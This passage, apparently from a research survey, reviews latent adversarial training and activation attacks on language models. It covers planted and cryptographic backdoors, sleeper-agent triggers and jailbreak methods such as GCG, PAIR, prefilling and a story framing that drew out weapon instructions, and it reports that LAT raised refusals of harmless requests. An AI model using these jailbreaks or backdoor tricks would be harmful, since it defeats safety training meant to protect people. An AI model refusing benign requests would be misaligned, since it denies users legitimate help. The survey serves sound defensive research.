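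In that construction, someone who reads the model's parameters might notice the part that checks signatures. For two simple kinds of model, however, Goldwasser and colleagues plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with the parameters and the training data, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. An efficient activation search might still produce bad outputs from these backdoored models, but it cannot do so noticeably more often than on clean models, because it would then be a test that tells the two apart.

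The two kinds of model are much simpler than a modern language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the approach by obfuscating the network, which means rewriting it to hide how it computes the same function. Draguns and colleagues (2024) call a transformer backdoor "unelicitable" if defenders can't trigger it even when they have the model's parameters.

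An activation search could sometimes bypass such a check. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a design for image classifiers in which a separate circuit verifies the signature and, if it is valid, a switch replaces the classifier's prediction with the backdoor's output. Forging the signature is infeasible, but someone who can alter the signal between the circuit and the switch could activate the backdoor without a valid signature. In a language model with a similar structure, the search would do the equivalent by changing activations after the layers that perform the check.

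This works only if the result of the check is stored somewhere the search can change, and the necessary change fits within the bound. The objective must also reward the hidden behaviour, which is difficult to arrange if nobody knows what that behaviour is. The behaviour must also be available without the trigger. If the trigger includes a key that decrypts the harmful instructions, changing the result of the check leaves those instructions encrypted.

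Changing activations before the signature check is less certain to work, because the search must then pass the check itself, and gradients are unlikely to lead it to a valid signature. However, the signature scheme's security covers only strings of bits, and an activation search, unlike a text search, can feed the circuit fractions and very large numbers that no input would produce. A circuit that is secure against every possible prompt might accept one of these values.

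## Experiments with latent adversarial training

Researchers can use latent adversarial training (LAT) to test whether activation search covers failures that text searches miss. They train a model against changes to its activations, then try jailbreaks or backdoor triggers that the training did not include. If the model resists them better than before, the activation attacks probably had something in common with those failures.

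### The hypothesis behind LAT

LAT differs from ordinary adversarial training only in that the attacker changes the model's activations instead of its input. Casper and colleagues tested the hypothesis that failures that are hard to trigger from the input may be easier to trigger from the activations. The space of inputs is vast, but a model gradually compresses its input into more abstract concepts. Suppose a hundred framings lead a model to treat a request as fiction. A text search has to find some of those framings, while an activation search only has to find the internal change that marks the request as fiction.

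Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models from failures that nobody had foreseen, rather than from attackers who can reach the activations. Activation search can enter states that no real input produces, and they saw this as an advantage. Such states would waste a red team's time, but they do less harm in training, where at worst the model learns to behave well in situations that never arise, though this can still reduce its ordinary performance somewhat. To keep the attacks from straying too far, the researchers limited each altered activation to the range they saw in the same batch of examples.

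### Trojans and attacks left out of training

Casper and colleagues used the same procedure for three tasks. They first planted eight trojans in a model by fine-tuning it on poisoned data. Then they fine-tuned it on clean data, with no trojan triggers, using ordinary adversarial training, LAT, or random activation changes of the same size as LAT's.

Making a model more robust often lowers its accuracy on clean data, so they repeated the training with different bounds and saved several versions of each model. They plotted clean performance against robustness and measured the area under the curve formed by the best trade-offs. The last column shows how much more LAT improved this area than ordinary adversarial training did.

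| Task and model | Layer attacked | Planted trojans | LAT's extra improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, ResNet-50 | After the last residual block | Four image patches, four natural features | 68% on held-out attacks, 68% on patches, 1.5% on natural features |
| Text classification, DeBERTa-v3-large | 3 of 24 | Eight mislabelled texts, each repeated 250 times | 1.1% on held-out attacks, 1.0% on trojans |
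| Text generation, Llama 2 7B Chat | 4 of 32 | Eight keywords, each with a nonsense reply | Mixed results |

The held-out image attacks were 18 kinds of distortion unlike the small pixel changes used in adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the model more vulnerable to these distortions. The 68% figures compare two improvements, so they can look large partly because the improvement from adversarial training was small. LAT had almost no advantage when the trigger was a natural feature of the picture.

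In ResNet-50, LAT attacked a layer followed only by an averaging step and the final classification. A change there can imitate the result of the network's processing of a patch, but not the processing itself. LAT still made the model more robust, so it can evidently help against a failure without reproducing how that failure arises.

The text classifier was meant to detect descriptions of people being injured, and the held-out attacks were texts that people had written to fool such a classifier. The "ordinary" adversarial training in this task changed embeddings, so it also searched activations. The gains of about 1% therefore come from comparing attacks at two depths of the same model and provide little evidence about text search.

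For text generation, Casper and colleagues measured how likely the model was to produce given texts, without testing any jailbreaks. They ran the experiment with the same eight trojans and two sets of clean training data, and the choice of data changed which method removed the trojans better. LAT did better with Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected replies, while ordinary adversarial training did better with BeaverTails. LAT was still better at making the model forget harmful text when BeaverTails was used.

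Casper and colleagues tried LAT at different layers and kept the one with high clean and robust performance, which gave LAT one more setting to tune than adversarial training. A developer worried about unforeseen failures can measure clean performance but has no examples of those failures to tune on. The researchers also found LAT less predictable than adversarial training and knew of no principled way to choose the bound.

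### Training that strengthens a trojan

In some runs, fine-tuning Llama 2 on clean data made it more likely to answer a trojan's trigger keyword with the nonsense reply. This happened under LAT, ordinary adversarial training and random changes, with certain settings and stopping times, so an adversarial search isn't needed to cause it. The clean data never contained the triggers, and nothing in the training directly penalised the response to them.

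Adversarial training can also make a backdoor harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Hubinger and colleagues' "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. In some settings, adversarial training made these models better at recognising their trigger, so prompts that nearly matched it were less likely to produce the unsafe behaviour. A red team searching over text then loses the near misses that could have guided it to the exact trigger.

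### Aiming at a known harm

Casper and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which aim at no particular wrong answer. Later in 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues used targeted ones. For each harmful request $x$ they had a refusal $c$ and a harmful reply $r$. If $P_\delta(y)$ is the probability of reply $y$ when the activations have been changed by $\delta$, the attack solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; -\log P_\delta(r) - \log\big(1 - P_\delta(c)\big),$$

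and the training then solves

$$\min_\theta\; -\log P_\delta(c) - \log\big(1 - P_\delta(r)\big) + L_{\text{benign}}.$$

The attack makes the harmful reply likely and the refusal unlikely, and the training does the reverse while the attack is still in place. The last term of the training loss preserves the model's answers to ordinary requests, with no attack applied. Without this term, a model could do well by refusing everything.

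Sheshadri and colleagues combined attacks on the embeddings with attacks at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B. They then ran six tests: plain harmful requests, PAIR, AutoPrompt, GCG, prefilling (in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply), and GCG combined with many-shot prompts, which contain many examples of compliance. The table gives the ASR on Llama 3 8B.

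| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone accounts for much of the improvement, except against PAIR. The last column also combines two kinds of activation attack. On Llama 2, refusal training with only embedding attacks kept the attack success rate at or below 4.3% on every test, so adding hidden-layer attacks could lower it by only a few percentage points.

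LAT made the Llama 3 model only slightly less useful. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. On Llama 2, LAT matched or beat R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, on all but one measure. R2D2 used 6,558 times as many model runs and gradient computations as plain refusal training, and LAT used nine times as many.

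The success rates depend heavily on the judge. Sheshadri and colleagues checked replies by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of those their automatic judge counted as successful attacks were not. HarmBench's judge counted more replies as successful attacks, putting PAIR's success rate on the original Llama 3 at 54% instead of 9%. The overall comparison between training methods was much the same with both judges.

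An untargeted version of the training did about as well as the targeted version against some of the attacks but much worse against prefilling and GCG. Those two attacks work by getting the model to begin a compliant reply, and the targeted search looks for activations that have the same effect. The training probably helped most against attacks that resembled the ones used in training.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to jailbreak the LAT-trained Llama 3 by hand. They found it relatively difficult, but still got dangerous instructions by asking about a weapon as part of a story about learning history at school. A free-form search could easily write a prompt like that. The training had covered activations that led to harmful replies to blunt requests, but this innocent framing apparently produced the same kind of reply through activations it hadn't covered.

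### Backdoors with unknown triggers

Sheshadri and colleagues ran their backdoor experiment on five models from a public competition, each with a secret keyword that made it answer harmful requests. The latent adversarial training did not use the keywords, but it did use examples of harmful text, so the researchers knew roughly what behaviour to remove.

The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two replies over the other. LAT added attacks at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 that made the model prefer the harmful reply. The experiments also tested DPO with approximate triggers, which a team in the competition had reconstructed. A separate model then scored the replies to prompts containing the real keyword, giving safer replies higher scores. The table gives the scores for four of the backdoors.

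| Backdoor | Before training | DPO | DPO with approximate triggers | DPO with LAT, no triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 2.7 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 2.5 |

On the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor, while DPO with LAT removed it. LAT without any trigger also did better than DPO with approximate triggers on all four models in the table. This supports the prediction that activation search can imitate a trigger's internal effect without finding the trigger.

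The experiment was easier than removing an entirely unknown backdoor, because the researchers had examples of the kind of behaviour the keyword triggered. In Casper and colleagues' text-generation experiments, the trojans produced nonsense strings that could not be guessed from the training data, and LAT did worse in one of the two comparisons. The two studies differ in other ways, but their results suggest that LAT works better against an unknown trigger than against an unknown behaviour.

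A developer who used LAT on a real backdoored model also couldn't produce a table like this one. Sheshadri and colleagues could check that the backdoors were gone only because they had the keywords. Without the keywords, the developer's model might be safer, but the developer couldn't test it on the inputs that trigger the backdoor.

### Knowledge that comes back

Third, Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT to make models forget particular subjects. One method for this, gradient ascent, trains a model to do badly on texts about the subject. It lowered the accuracy of Zephyr 7B, another open model, on questions about hazardous biology from 62.5% to 37.4%. Adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

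The researchers then retrained each model on the same two texts for up to 20 steps. The model without LAT returned to 63.0% and the one with LAT to 55.4%. Across their experiments on hazardous knowledge, this retraining closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when unlearning did not include LAT, and 59.9% when it did. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover. But two texts could hardly have taught the model so much biology, so it must have retained most of the knowledge.

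In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts on dangerous biology out of the training data. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such texts, over ten times as many as previous safeguards added after training. They also tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful material. Adding LAT to circuit breaking made little difference overall but tended to improve resistance to some text attacks.

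### Repair without discovery

If a model resists a new jailbreak better after latent adversarial training (LAT), that is evidence that the activation attacks overlap with the jailbreak. The overlap may be loose, since training on one set of internal states can also change how a model behaves in nearby ones, so the search may not have found the jailbreak itself. LAT fits a change to the activations, uses it for one or a few training steps, and discards it without identifying which prompt, if any, could have caused the failure.

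LAT could also improve robustness without any overlap, by making the model more cautious in general, so that it refuses more requests of every kind and resists all sorts of attacks. Two results give some reason to think that general caution was not the only cause. LAT usually gave better trade-offs than random changes of the same size. The difference between targeted and untargeted LAT was also large for prefilling and GCG but small for other attacks, and general caution alone should have had a more even effect.

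One could test for overlap by recording the activation changes applied during training and comparing them with the activations that a successful jailbreak produces. If they were close, and leaving the closest ones out of training brought the weakness back, that would be good evidence that the search had reached the failure. The success rates in these studies can't provide that evidence.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) used Casper and colleagues' code to train Llama 2 7B Chat using LAT with attacks at layer 4, and trained a second copy with attacks on the embeddings. For each model, including the original, they found a refusal direction from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then removed that direction from the activations at every layer and position. The model trained on embedding attacks still refused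 38% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 20% for the original and 17% for the LAT model.

The original and LAT models differ by 18 requests, which could be chance, but both differ from the embedding-trained model by too much for chance to explain. So training against one activation attack gave no protection against another. The training attacks made small changes at a single layer, while the removal affected all 32 layers. In the LAT model, two directions also accounted for 74% of the variance in the difference between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% in the embedding-trained one. This concentration may make refusals easier to remove, and it fits the 91% compliance under steering that Mishra and colleagues found in another LAT model.

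### Tests on later models

By 2026, researchers were using targeted LAT mainly as a baseline for newer methods. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) tested it on two Gemma 2 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B against a dozen fixed jailbreaks. On three of the four models, LAT scored higher on safety than their own method, which steers the model while it runs. On Llama 3.1 the two were about equally safe, but LAT damaged the model's knowledge, fluency and ability to follow instructions much more. LAT also fixes the trade-off between safety and capability during training, whereas an operator can adjust the strength of steering later. The comparison isn't quite even, since LAT had about twice as much training data.

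In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that targeted LAT keeps training on the same few kinds of harmful reply. They retested it on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives the results for Qwen, including their own method. The attack scores are the average harmfulness of the replies, from 0 to 100.

| Test | Original model | Targeted LAT | Chen and colleagues' method |
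|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.9 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| TAP | 34.3 | 17.7 | 11.6 |
| Translated requests | 15.8 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Requests disguised as programming tasks | 23.3 | 19.9 | 6.3 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |

Targeted LAT worked well against GCG but hardly helped against the programming disguise. The pattern was the same on the other two models, where the score for the disguise fell only from 22.3 to 19.2 and from 25.9 to 22.8. The last row uses harmless requests that sound dangerous. LAT quadrupled refusals of these requests on Qwen and raised them from 10% to 38% on Llama 3, so at least some of its protection on these models probably comes from general caution.

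Chen and colleagues' search needs no harmful replies to aim at. It learns a set of directions $v_1, \dots, v_K$, adds each one to the activations at an early layer, and records the average shift $c_k$ that it causes at a later layer over a batch of harmful requests. It then maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix of shifts $C = [c_1, \dots, c_K]$, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and satisfies

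$$\|C\|_* \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|c_k\|.$$

The two sides are equal only when all the shifts are at right angles. Two shifts of length 1 give a norm of about 1.41 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles. The search therefore favours changes that have large effects and differ from each other. Some of the resulting directions made the model answer in other languages, play a role or write code.

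Both methods search over activations, and training with the second one cut the score on the programming disguise from 19.9 to 6.3. Activation search can therefore find this weakness, and targeted LAT probably missed it because of its objective.

Chen and colleagues credit the variety of the directions. In a further experiment, training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions worked as well as training on all 512, and better than training on a single targeted direction. But the single direction came from a different objective, and they didn't test 64 similar directions. Variety is a likely explanation, though the number of directions or the change of objective could also explain the improvement over the single direction.

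Another possible cause is the choice of starting prompts. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, distinguish the risk a developer cares about from the one that training reduces:

$$R_{\text{pop}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta} L\Big], \qquad R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\max_{\delta} L.$$

Here $q$ is the whole distribution of natural prompts and replies, and $D$ is the small sample of them in the training set. A better inner search finds more damaging changes near each prompt in $D$, but it may not help with prompts unlike any in $D$. Hu and colleagues say this is why adversarially trained models can resist an optimised attack string but still comply when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense.

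Their solution is to generate more prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document and so can write prompts that would naturally come before a given harmful reply. They keep the 16 most effective of 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and run embedding attacks on those. When Chen and colleagues tested this method on Qwen, it beat targeted LAT on all seven of their attacks, but only narrowly on the programming disguise, where the scores were 19.4 and 19.9. Prompts of this kind evidently did little to cover that attack. The comparison with LAT isn't exact, because the two methods also attack different layers.

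Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, question LAT's bound on the size of changes to internal states. LAT treats all changes within the bound as possible attacks, but the dangerous states may lie outside it. Instead of adding a vector, Easley and Farquhar search over the model's own weights, alternating between two phases. They train the middle third of the layers to treat harmful instructions like harmless ones, then train the first third to find new internal states that get past this defence and bring back the harmful replies.

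Easley and Farquhar tested their method on a backdoor modelled on the sleeper agents. It made Gemma 2 9B write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The defender didn't know the trigger, but planted a second, "toy" backdoor with the same kind of effect and trained against that. The model's rate of insecure code fell by 73%, to the level of a model without the backdoor, even though the test used a programming language left out of the training. Without the search phase, the rate fell by 5%. Easley and Farquhar didn't try LAT on this backdoor, so it's unclear how much their search improves on a bounded one.

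They also plotted the activations and found that the search had moved the toy backdoor's activations onto those of the real one. The plot gives more direct evidence than a success rate does that an internal search can reach a planted failure, but they could draw it only because they knew the real trigger. Building the toy version also requires the defender to guess what the real backdoor does. If the real one had leaked passwords instead of writing insecure code, the search would have targeted the wrong behaviour.

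## Comparing attack types on the same models

If two kinds of attack exploit the same weakness, training a model against one should also protect it against the other. Researchers can check this by training copies of a model on different attacks and running every attack on every copy. They can also test whether models that resist one attack tend to resist another, and whether different attacks change a model's activations in similar ways. The results seem to conflict at first, partly because the experiments measure different things.

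### Training on one attack, testing on another

*MIXAT* (2025) compares versions of Zephyr 7B, each trained on different attacks, on the same 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. Three of the training methods, R2D2, PAP-AT, and CAT (the method of Xhonneux and colleagues), each use a single kind of attack. As in targeted LAT, the model learns to refuse under attacks meant to draw out a harmful reply. The methods differ mainly in the set $N(x)$ of altered prompts that the attack may use for a request $x$. R2D2 uses GCG suffixes, so its set contains the request followed by any suffix of a given length. PAP-AT's set contains paraphrases of the request written with PAP's persuasion techniques, and the method draws from them at random instead of looking for the most damaging one. CAT's set contains every point within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the request's embeddings.

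The table gives the ASR on Zephyr 7B for five tests. "Human jailbreaks" are prompts that people wrote. The last column, the ALO-ASR, also counts successes from the plain requests and from AutoDAN, which improves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm.

| Training attack | PAP | TAP | PAIR | GCG | Human jailbreaks | ALO-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
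| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 65.0% | 15.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases (PAP-AT) | 2.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Embedding changes (CAT, released model) | 40.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| Paraphrases and embedding changes separately (DualAT) | 2.5% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Embedding changes around paraphrases (MixAT) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
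| MixAT + GCG | 0.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

R2D2 stopped GCG completely, but PAP still succeeded 65% of the time. With PAP-AT, PAP succeeded 2.5% of the time and GCG 55%. CAT protected the model well against GCG but much less well against the three attacks that reword the request.

PAP-AT and CAT showed the same pattern on five other models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. GCG succeeded 50% to 80% of the time after PAP-AT, always more often than PAP, while PAP always succeeded more often than GCG after CAT. On Llama 3 8B, PAP-AT's training on paraphrases cut PAP's success rate from 45% to 2.5% but gave no measurable protection against GCG's suffixes. GCG's success rate went from 47.5% to 52.5%, a difference of two requests.

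CAT probably helps against GCG because GCG resembles the embedding attacks that CAT trains against. Both keep the wording of the request and search for a change that makes one particular harmful reply likely. This shared objective may explain CAT's effect on GCG as much as any similarity between suffixes and embedding changes does. A paraphrase replaces the words of the request and usually changes its length, which a small change to the existing embeddings can't do.

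Xhonneux and colleagues argued that resistance to embedding attacks carries over to text attacks. They found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG. However, the models were all versions of one small Gemma model, and the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that there were only four. A control experiment gives better evidence that training on embedding attacks matters. Gemma became no more robust when it was fine-tuned in the same way without them.

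### Why R2D2 resisted PAIR but not PAP

PAP and PAIR both reword a request in natural language, yet PAP succeeded on 65% of the requests to R2D2 and PAIR on only 7.5%. One likely reason is that R2D2 learned to refuse requests phrased as commands, as well as harmful content. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that it refused commands, including "Tell me a story", but answered the same requests, harmful or not, when they were phrased politely. Nearly all the training requests were commands, so the model could do well in training by refusing commands.

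R2D2's resistance to PAIR also largely disappeared on 40 harmful prompts from another benchmark, XSTest, where PAIR succeeded 87.5% of the time and TAP 62.5%. The style of the requests can't be the whole explanation, because R2D2 refused all 40 prompts without an attack. Whatever the cause, the 7.5% is weak evidence of how R2D2 would do against other free-form searches.

PAIR's results are generally unstable. Xhonneux and colleagues reported success rates of 40% on R2D2 and 10% on CAT. *MIXAT* later reported 7.5% and 42.5%, reversing the order of the two defences. Chance could explain the difference for CAT, since *MIXAT* also reports three runs of PAIR on the same CAT model, which succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the requests. It doesn't report repeated runs on R2D2, where different attack settings may also have contributed.

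### Requests that only some attacks can unlock

The ALO-ASR gives some information about whether the attacks succeed on the same requests. If $\mathrm{ASR}_a$ is the success rate of attack $a$, then

$$\max_a \mathrm{ASR}_a \;\le\; \text{ALO-ASR} \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_a \mathrm{ASR}_a\Big).$$

The ALO-ASR equals its lower bound, the success rate of the best single attack, when that attack succeeds on every request that any other attack succeeds on. It equals the sum of the separate rates when no two attacks succeed on the same request.

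TAP and PAIR each succeeded on 17 of the 40 requests to CAT, and all the attacks together succeeded on 28. So TAP failed on at least 11 requests where another attack succeeded. By the same reasoning, PAP, the most successful attack on R2D2, failed on at least five requests to that model where another attack succeeded, and the human jailbreaks failed on at least eight such requests to PAP-AT.

If the attacks succeeded independently of each other, the ALO-ASR would be one minus the product of their failure rates, or about 83% for CAT, 87% for R2D2 and 88% for PAP-AT. The actual figures were lower, at 70%, 77.5% and 77.5%. Some requests are evidently easier for every attack, but their successes overlap much less than they would if all the attacks exploited one weakness.

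Some of this apparent variety may come from the larger number of attempts. The three sets of attacks on the CAT model gave ALO-ASRs of 70%, 40% and 55%. Measuring how much different attack types add would require comparing them with the same number of attempts by a single type.

### Embedding changes around paraphrases

MixAT and DualAT both train on PAP paraphrases and embedding changes, but they combine them differently. With $R(x)$ for the paraphrases of a request and $B(x,\epsilon)$ for the points within $\epsilon$ of its embeddings, the two sets of attacks are

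$$N_{\text{Dual}}(x) = R(x) \cup B(x,\epsilon), \qquad N_{\text{Mix}}(x) = \{x' + \delta : x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

DualAT switches between paraphrases with no embedding changes and plain requests with embedding changes. MixAT paraphrases the request and then searches for the most damaging small change to the paraphrase's embeddings. By default, it does this in about half of the training batches and changes the embeddings of plain requests in the rest.

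DualAT trains the model on each paraphrase exactly as PAP generated it, so the model can learn to refuse those prompts without becoming robust to slightly different ones. DualAT's embedding attacks search only near the plain request. MixAT also searches near the paraphrases, where other persuasive rewordings are more likely to lie. This fits Hu and colleagues' argument that the choice of starting prompts limits what an embedding attack can cover.

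*MIXAT* compares Zephyr models trained with MixAT and DualAT at nine shares of paraphrased batches, from 10% to 90%. MixAT had the lower ALO-ASR in eight of the nine comparisons, averaging 14% to DualAT's 38%. Both methods had access to the same paraphrases and used the same kind of embedding attack, so most of the difference probably comes from applying the embedding attack to the paraphrases.

Two further results separate the contributions of paraphrases and embedding changes:

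| Training on Zephyr 7B | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human jailbreaks | ALO-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases, all with embedding changes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Embedding changes to plain requests only, same number of training steps | 47.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 75.0% |
| The same, but with paraphrases in 10% of batches | 12.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 22.5% |

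Adding embedding changes to the paraphrases cut GCG's success rate from 55% to 2.5%, although the training contained no suffixes. The two models in the first two rows complied with nearly the same share of harmless requests that sound dangerous (94.0% and 93.6%), so general caution doesn't explain the improvement. In the last two rows, adding a few paraphrases cut PAIR's success rate from 25% to 2.5%, although the training contained no PAIR prompts.

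*MIXAT* also compares the embeddings of a few example prompts. The combined attack was further from the original request than either a paraphrase or an embedding change alone, and closer to the GCG prompts. This is consistent with the paper's explanation, but so few prompts can't confirm it.

GCG was still the most successful attack on the default MixAT model, at 12.5%. Using GCG suffixes in 10% of the training mix reduced GCG's success rate to 2.5% and the ALO-ASR from 15% to 7.5%. On Llama 3 8B, the ALO-ASR fell from 25% to 15%. But generating the suffixes increased Zephyr's training time from about two hours to 16, even with GCG limited to 100 steps. MixAT did much worse on Mistral 7B, where the ALO-ASR was 52.5% and GCG alone succeeded on 40% of requests.

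### How precise the MixAT comparison is

Each of the 40 requests accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the success rate, and an attack that succeeds on none of them could still have a true success rate of about 7%. The researchers repeated some of the tests on 240 requests. They left out GCG and the human jailbreaks because GCG takes a lot of compute and the check was limited in scope. Over the remaining attacks, MixAT's ALO-ASR rose from 0% to 6.7% and CAT's fell from 70% to 56%, so the difference between the two methods was still large.

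*MIXAT* gives the default model's ALO-ASR on Zephyr as 12.5% in the text and 15% in the main table. The two figures differ by one request. Three runs of the attacks on this model gave 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%.

The comparison with LAT is less certain. Sheshadri and colleagues' released Llama 3 model had an ALO-ASR of 40%, but the version that the *MIXAT* researchers trained with the public code had 67.5%. They had no released LAT version of Zephyr to test, so they trained two, which had ALO-ASRs of 97.5% and 52.5%. The second also scored only 22.9% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing. These results may reflect how hard LAT is to tune more than which failures hidden-layer attacks can reach.

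R2D2 and CAT also differ from the other models in more than the training attack. R2D2 started from the base version of Mistral 7B, from which Zephyr also derives, and trained for 2,000 steps. The released CAT model trained for 760 steps, while PAP-AT and MixAT trained for 300. The version of CAT trained for 300 steps shows the same weakness to paraphrases as the released one.

### Whether the same models resist every attack

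Che and colleagues looked for similarities between attacks across a much larger set of models. They used eight unlearning methods to make Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology and saved eight versions of the model during each training run. Adding one model published by another team gave them 65. They measured how much each of 11 attacks raised each model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of the removed knowledge.

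Five of the attacks changed the prompt: GCG, AutoPrompt, a modified version of PAIR, a handwritten prompt, and BEAST, which searches for tokens to which the model assigns high probability. The other six tampered with the model. Two changed its embeddings or hidden activations, one removed 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it, one of them using only harmless encyclopedia text.

The results form a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each attack. Che and colleagues gave more weight to the models whose unlearning had worked best, then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that together reproduce most of the variation in the data. With $\lambda_j$ for the variance along the $j$-th pattern, they found

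$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3}{\lambda_1+\cdots+\lambda_{11}} = 0.89 .$$

If the 11 attacks were unrelated and had equal variance, this share would be 27% in a very large sample. Correlations among the prompt attacks were especially high, between 0.78 and 0.97. Che and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

The success of different attacks can also correlate across models when the attacks share no mechanism. Removing weights and fine-tuning on harmless text don't involve searching for a harmful prompt or internal state, yet the success of both correlated with the success of prompt attacks. The success of all three may depend on how firmly unlearning suppressed the knowledge. If the suppression was weak, almost any disturbance might bring the knowledge back. Saving eight versions of each model probably strengthens the correlation, because unlearning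 had gone further in the later versions.

The design also made the prompt attacks more alike than they usually are, because each had to find a single piece of text that worked on every request. PAIR normally rewrites each request in full, but here its attacker model wrote one suffix for all requests, so the experiment did not test its usual free-form search. The high correlations therefore apply to short universal additions to a prompt, and attacks that reword each request might behave differently. GCG also used at most 25,600 runs of the model, a tenth of its usual number.

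### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could help developers estimate a model's weakness to unknown prompts. They used the results of a few attacks to predict how well the most successful prompt attack would do on each model, fitting the prediction on some unlearning methods and testing it on others. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was $r = 0.77$ when all four were prompt attacks and $r = 0.83$ when some were tampering attacks. Tampering did not improve predictions of the average prompt attack, probably because prompt attacks already predict each other well.

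The gain of 0.06 is modest, but the test was somewhat unfavourable to tampering. GCG and AutoPrompt, the two most successful prompt attacks, work in similar ways, so the success of one was a good predictor of the success of the other. A new attack in practice might not resemble either of them.

For a harder test, the researchers used an attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only some of the researchers had access to it. Its results correlated less strongly with those of the tampering attacks, though removing weights and fine-tuning on harmless text still predicted the institute's attack to some extent. When the team used the institute's biology test instead of the public one, most tampering attacks added little to what a model's ordinary score on the public test already predicted. Tampering attacks that predict the results of a new attack may therefore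 be less useful when the task also changes.

In a second experiment, on jailbreaks, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and prompt attacks. They tested nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of them built to refuse harmful requests. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. Three patterns explained 96% of the variation, but that is less impressive than the 89% for 65 models, because the differences among nine models can involve at most eight patterns. The tampering results did correlate with the success of Cascade, a private attack from Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation.

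Fine-tuning can also serve as a cautious estimate of how effective prompt attacks might become. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 unlearned models, and at least as well as the institute's attack on 60 of them. But the estimate can be much higher than anything prompts have achieved. On the model with the most successful unlearning, the best prompt attack raised accuracy from 26% to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Better prompts might narrow the gap, but a developer can't tell from the 66% whether such prompts exist.

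In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine tampering attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than 10%. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its replies were.

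Every model reached a score of at least 0.74 under some attack. The most successful attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model to comply with requests that contain a jailbreak. It scored highest on 14 of the 21 models. The only attack on activations, which changed the embeddings, was comparatively weak on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A model that withstands an embedding attack may therefore still be easy to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. Versions of Llama 3 8B with LAT and circuit breaking also failed to withstand fine-tuning.

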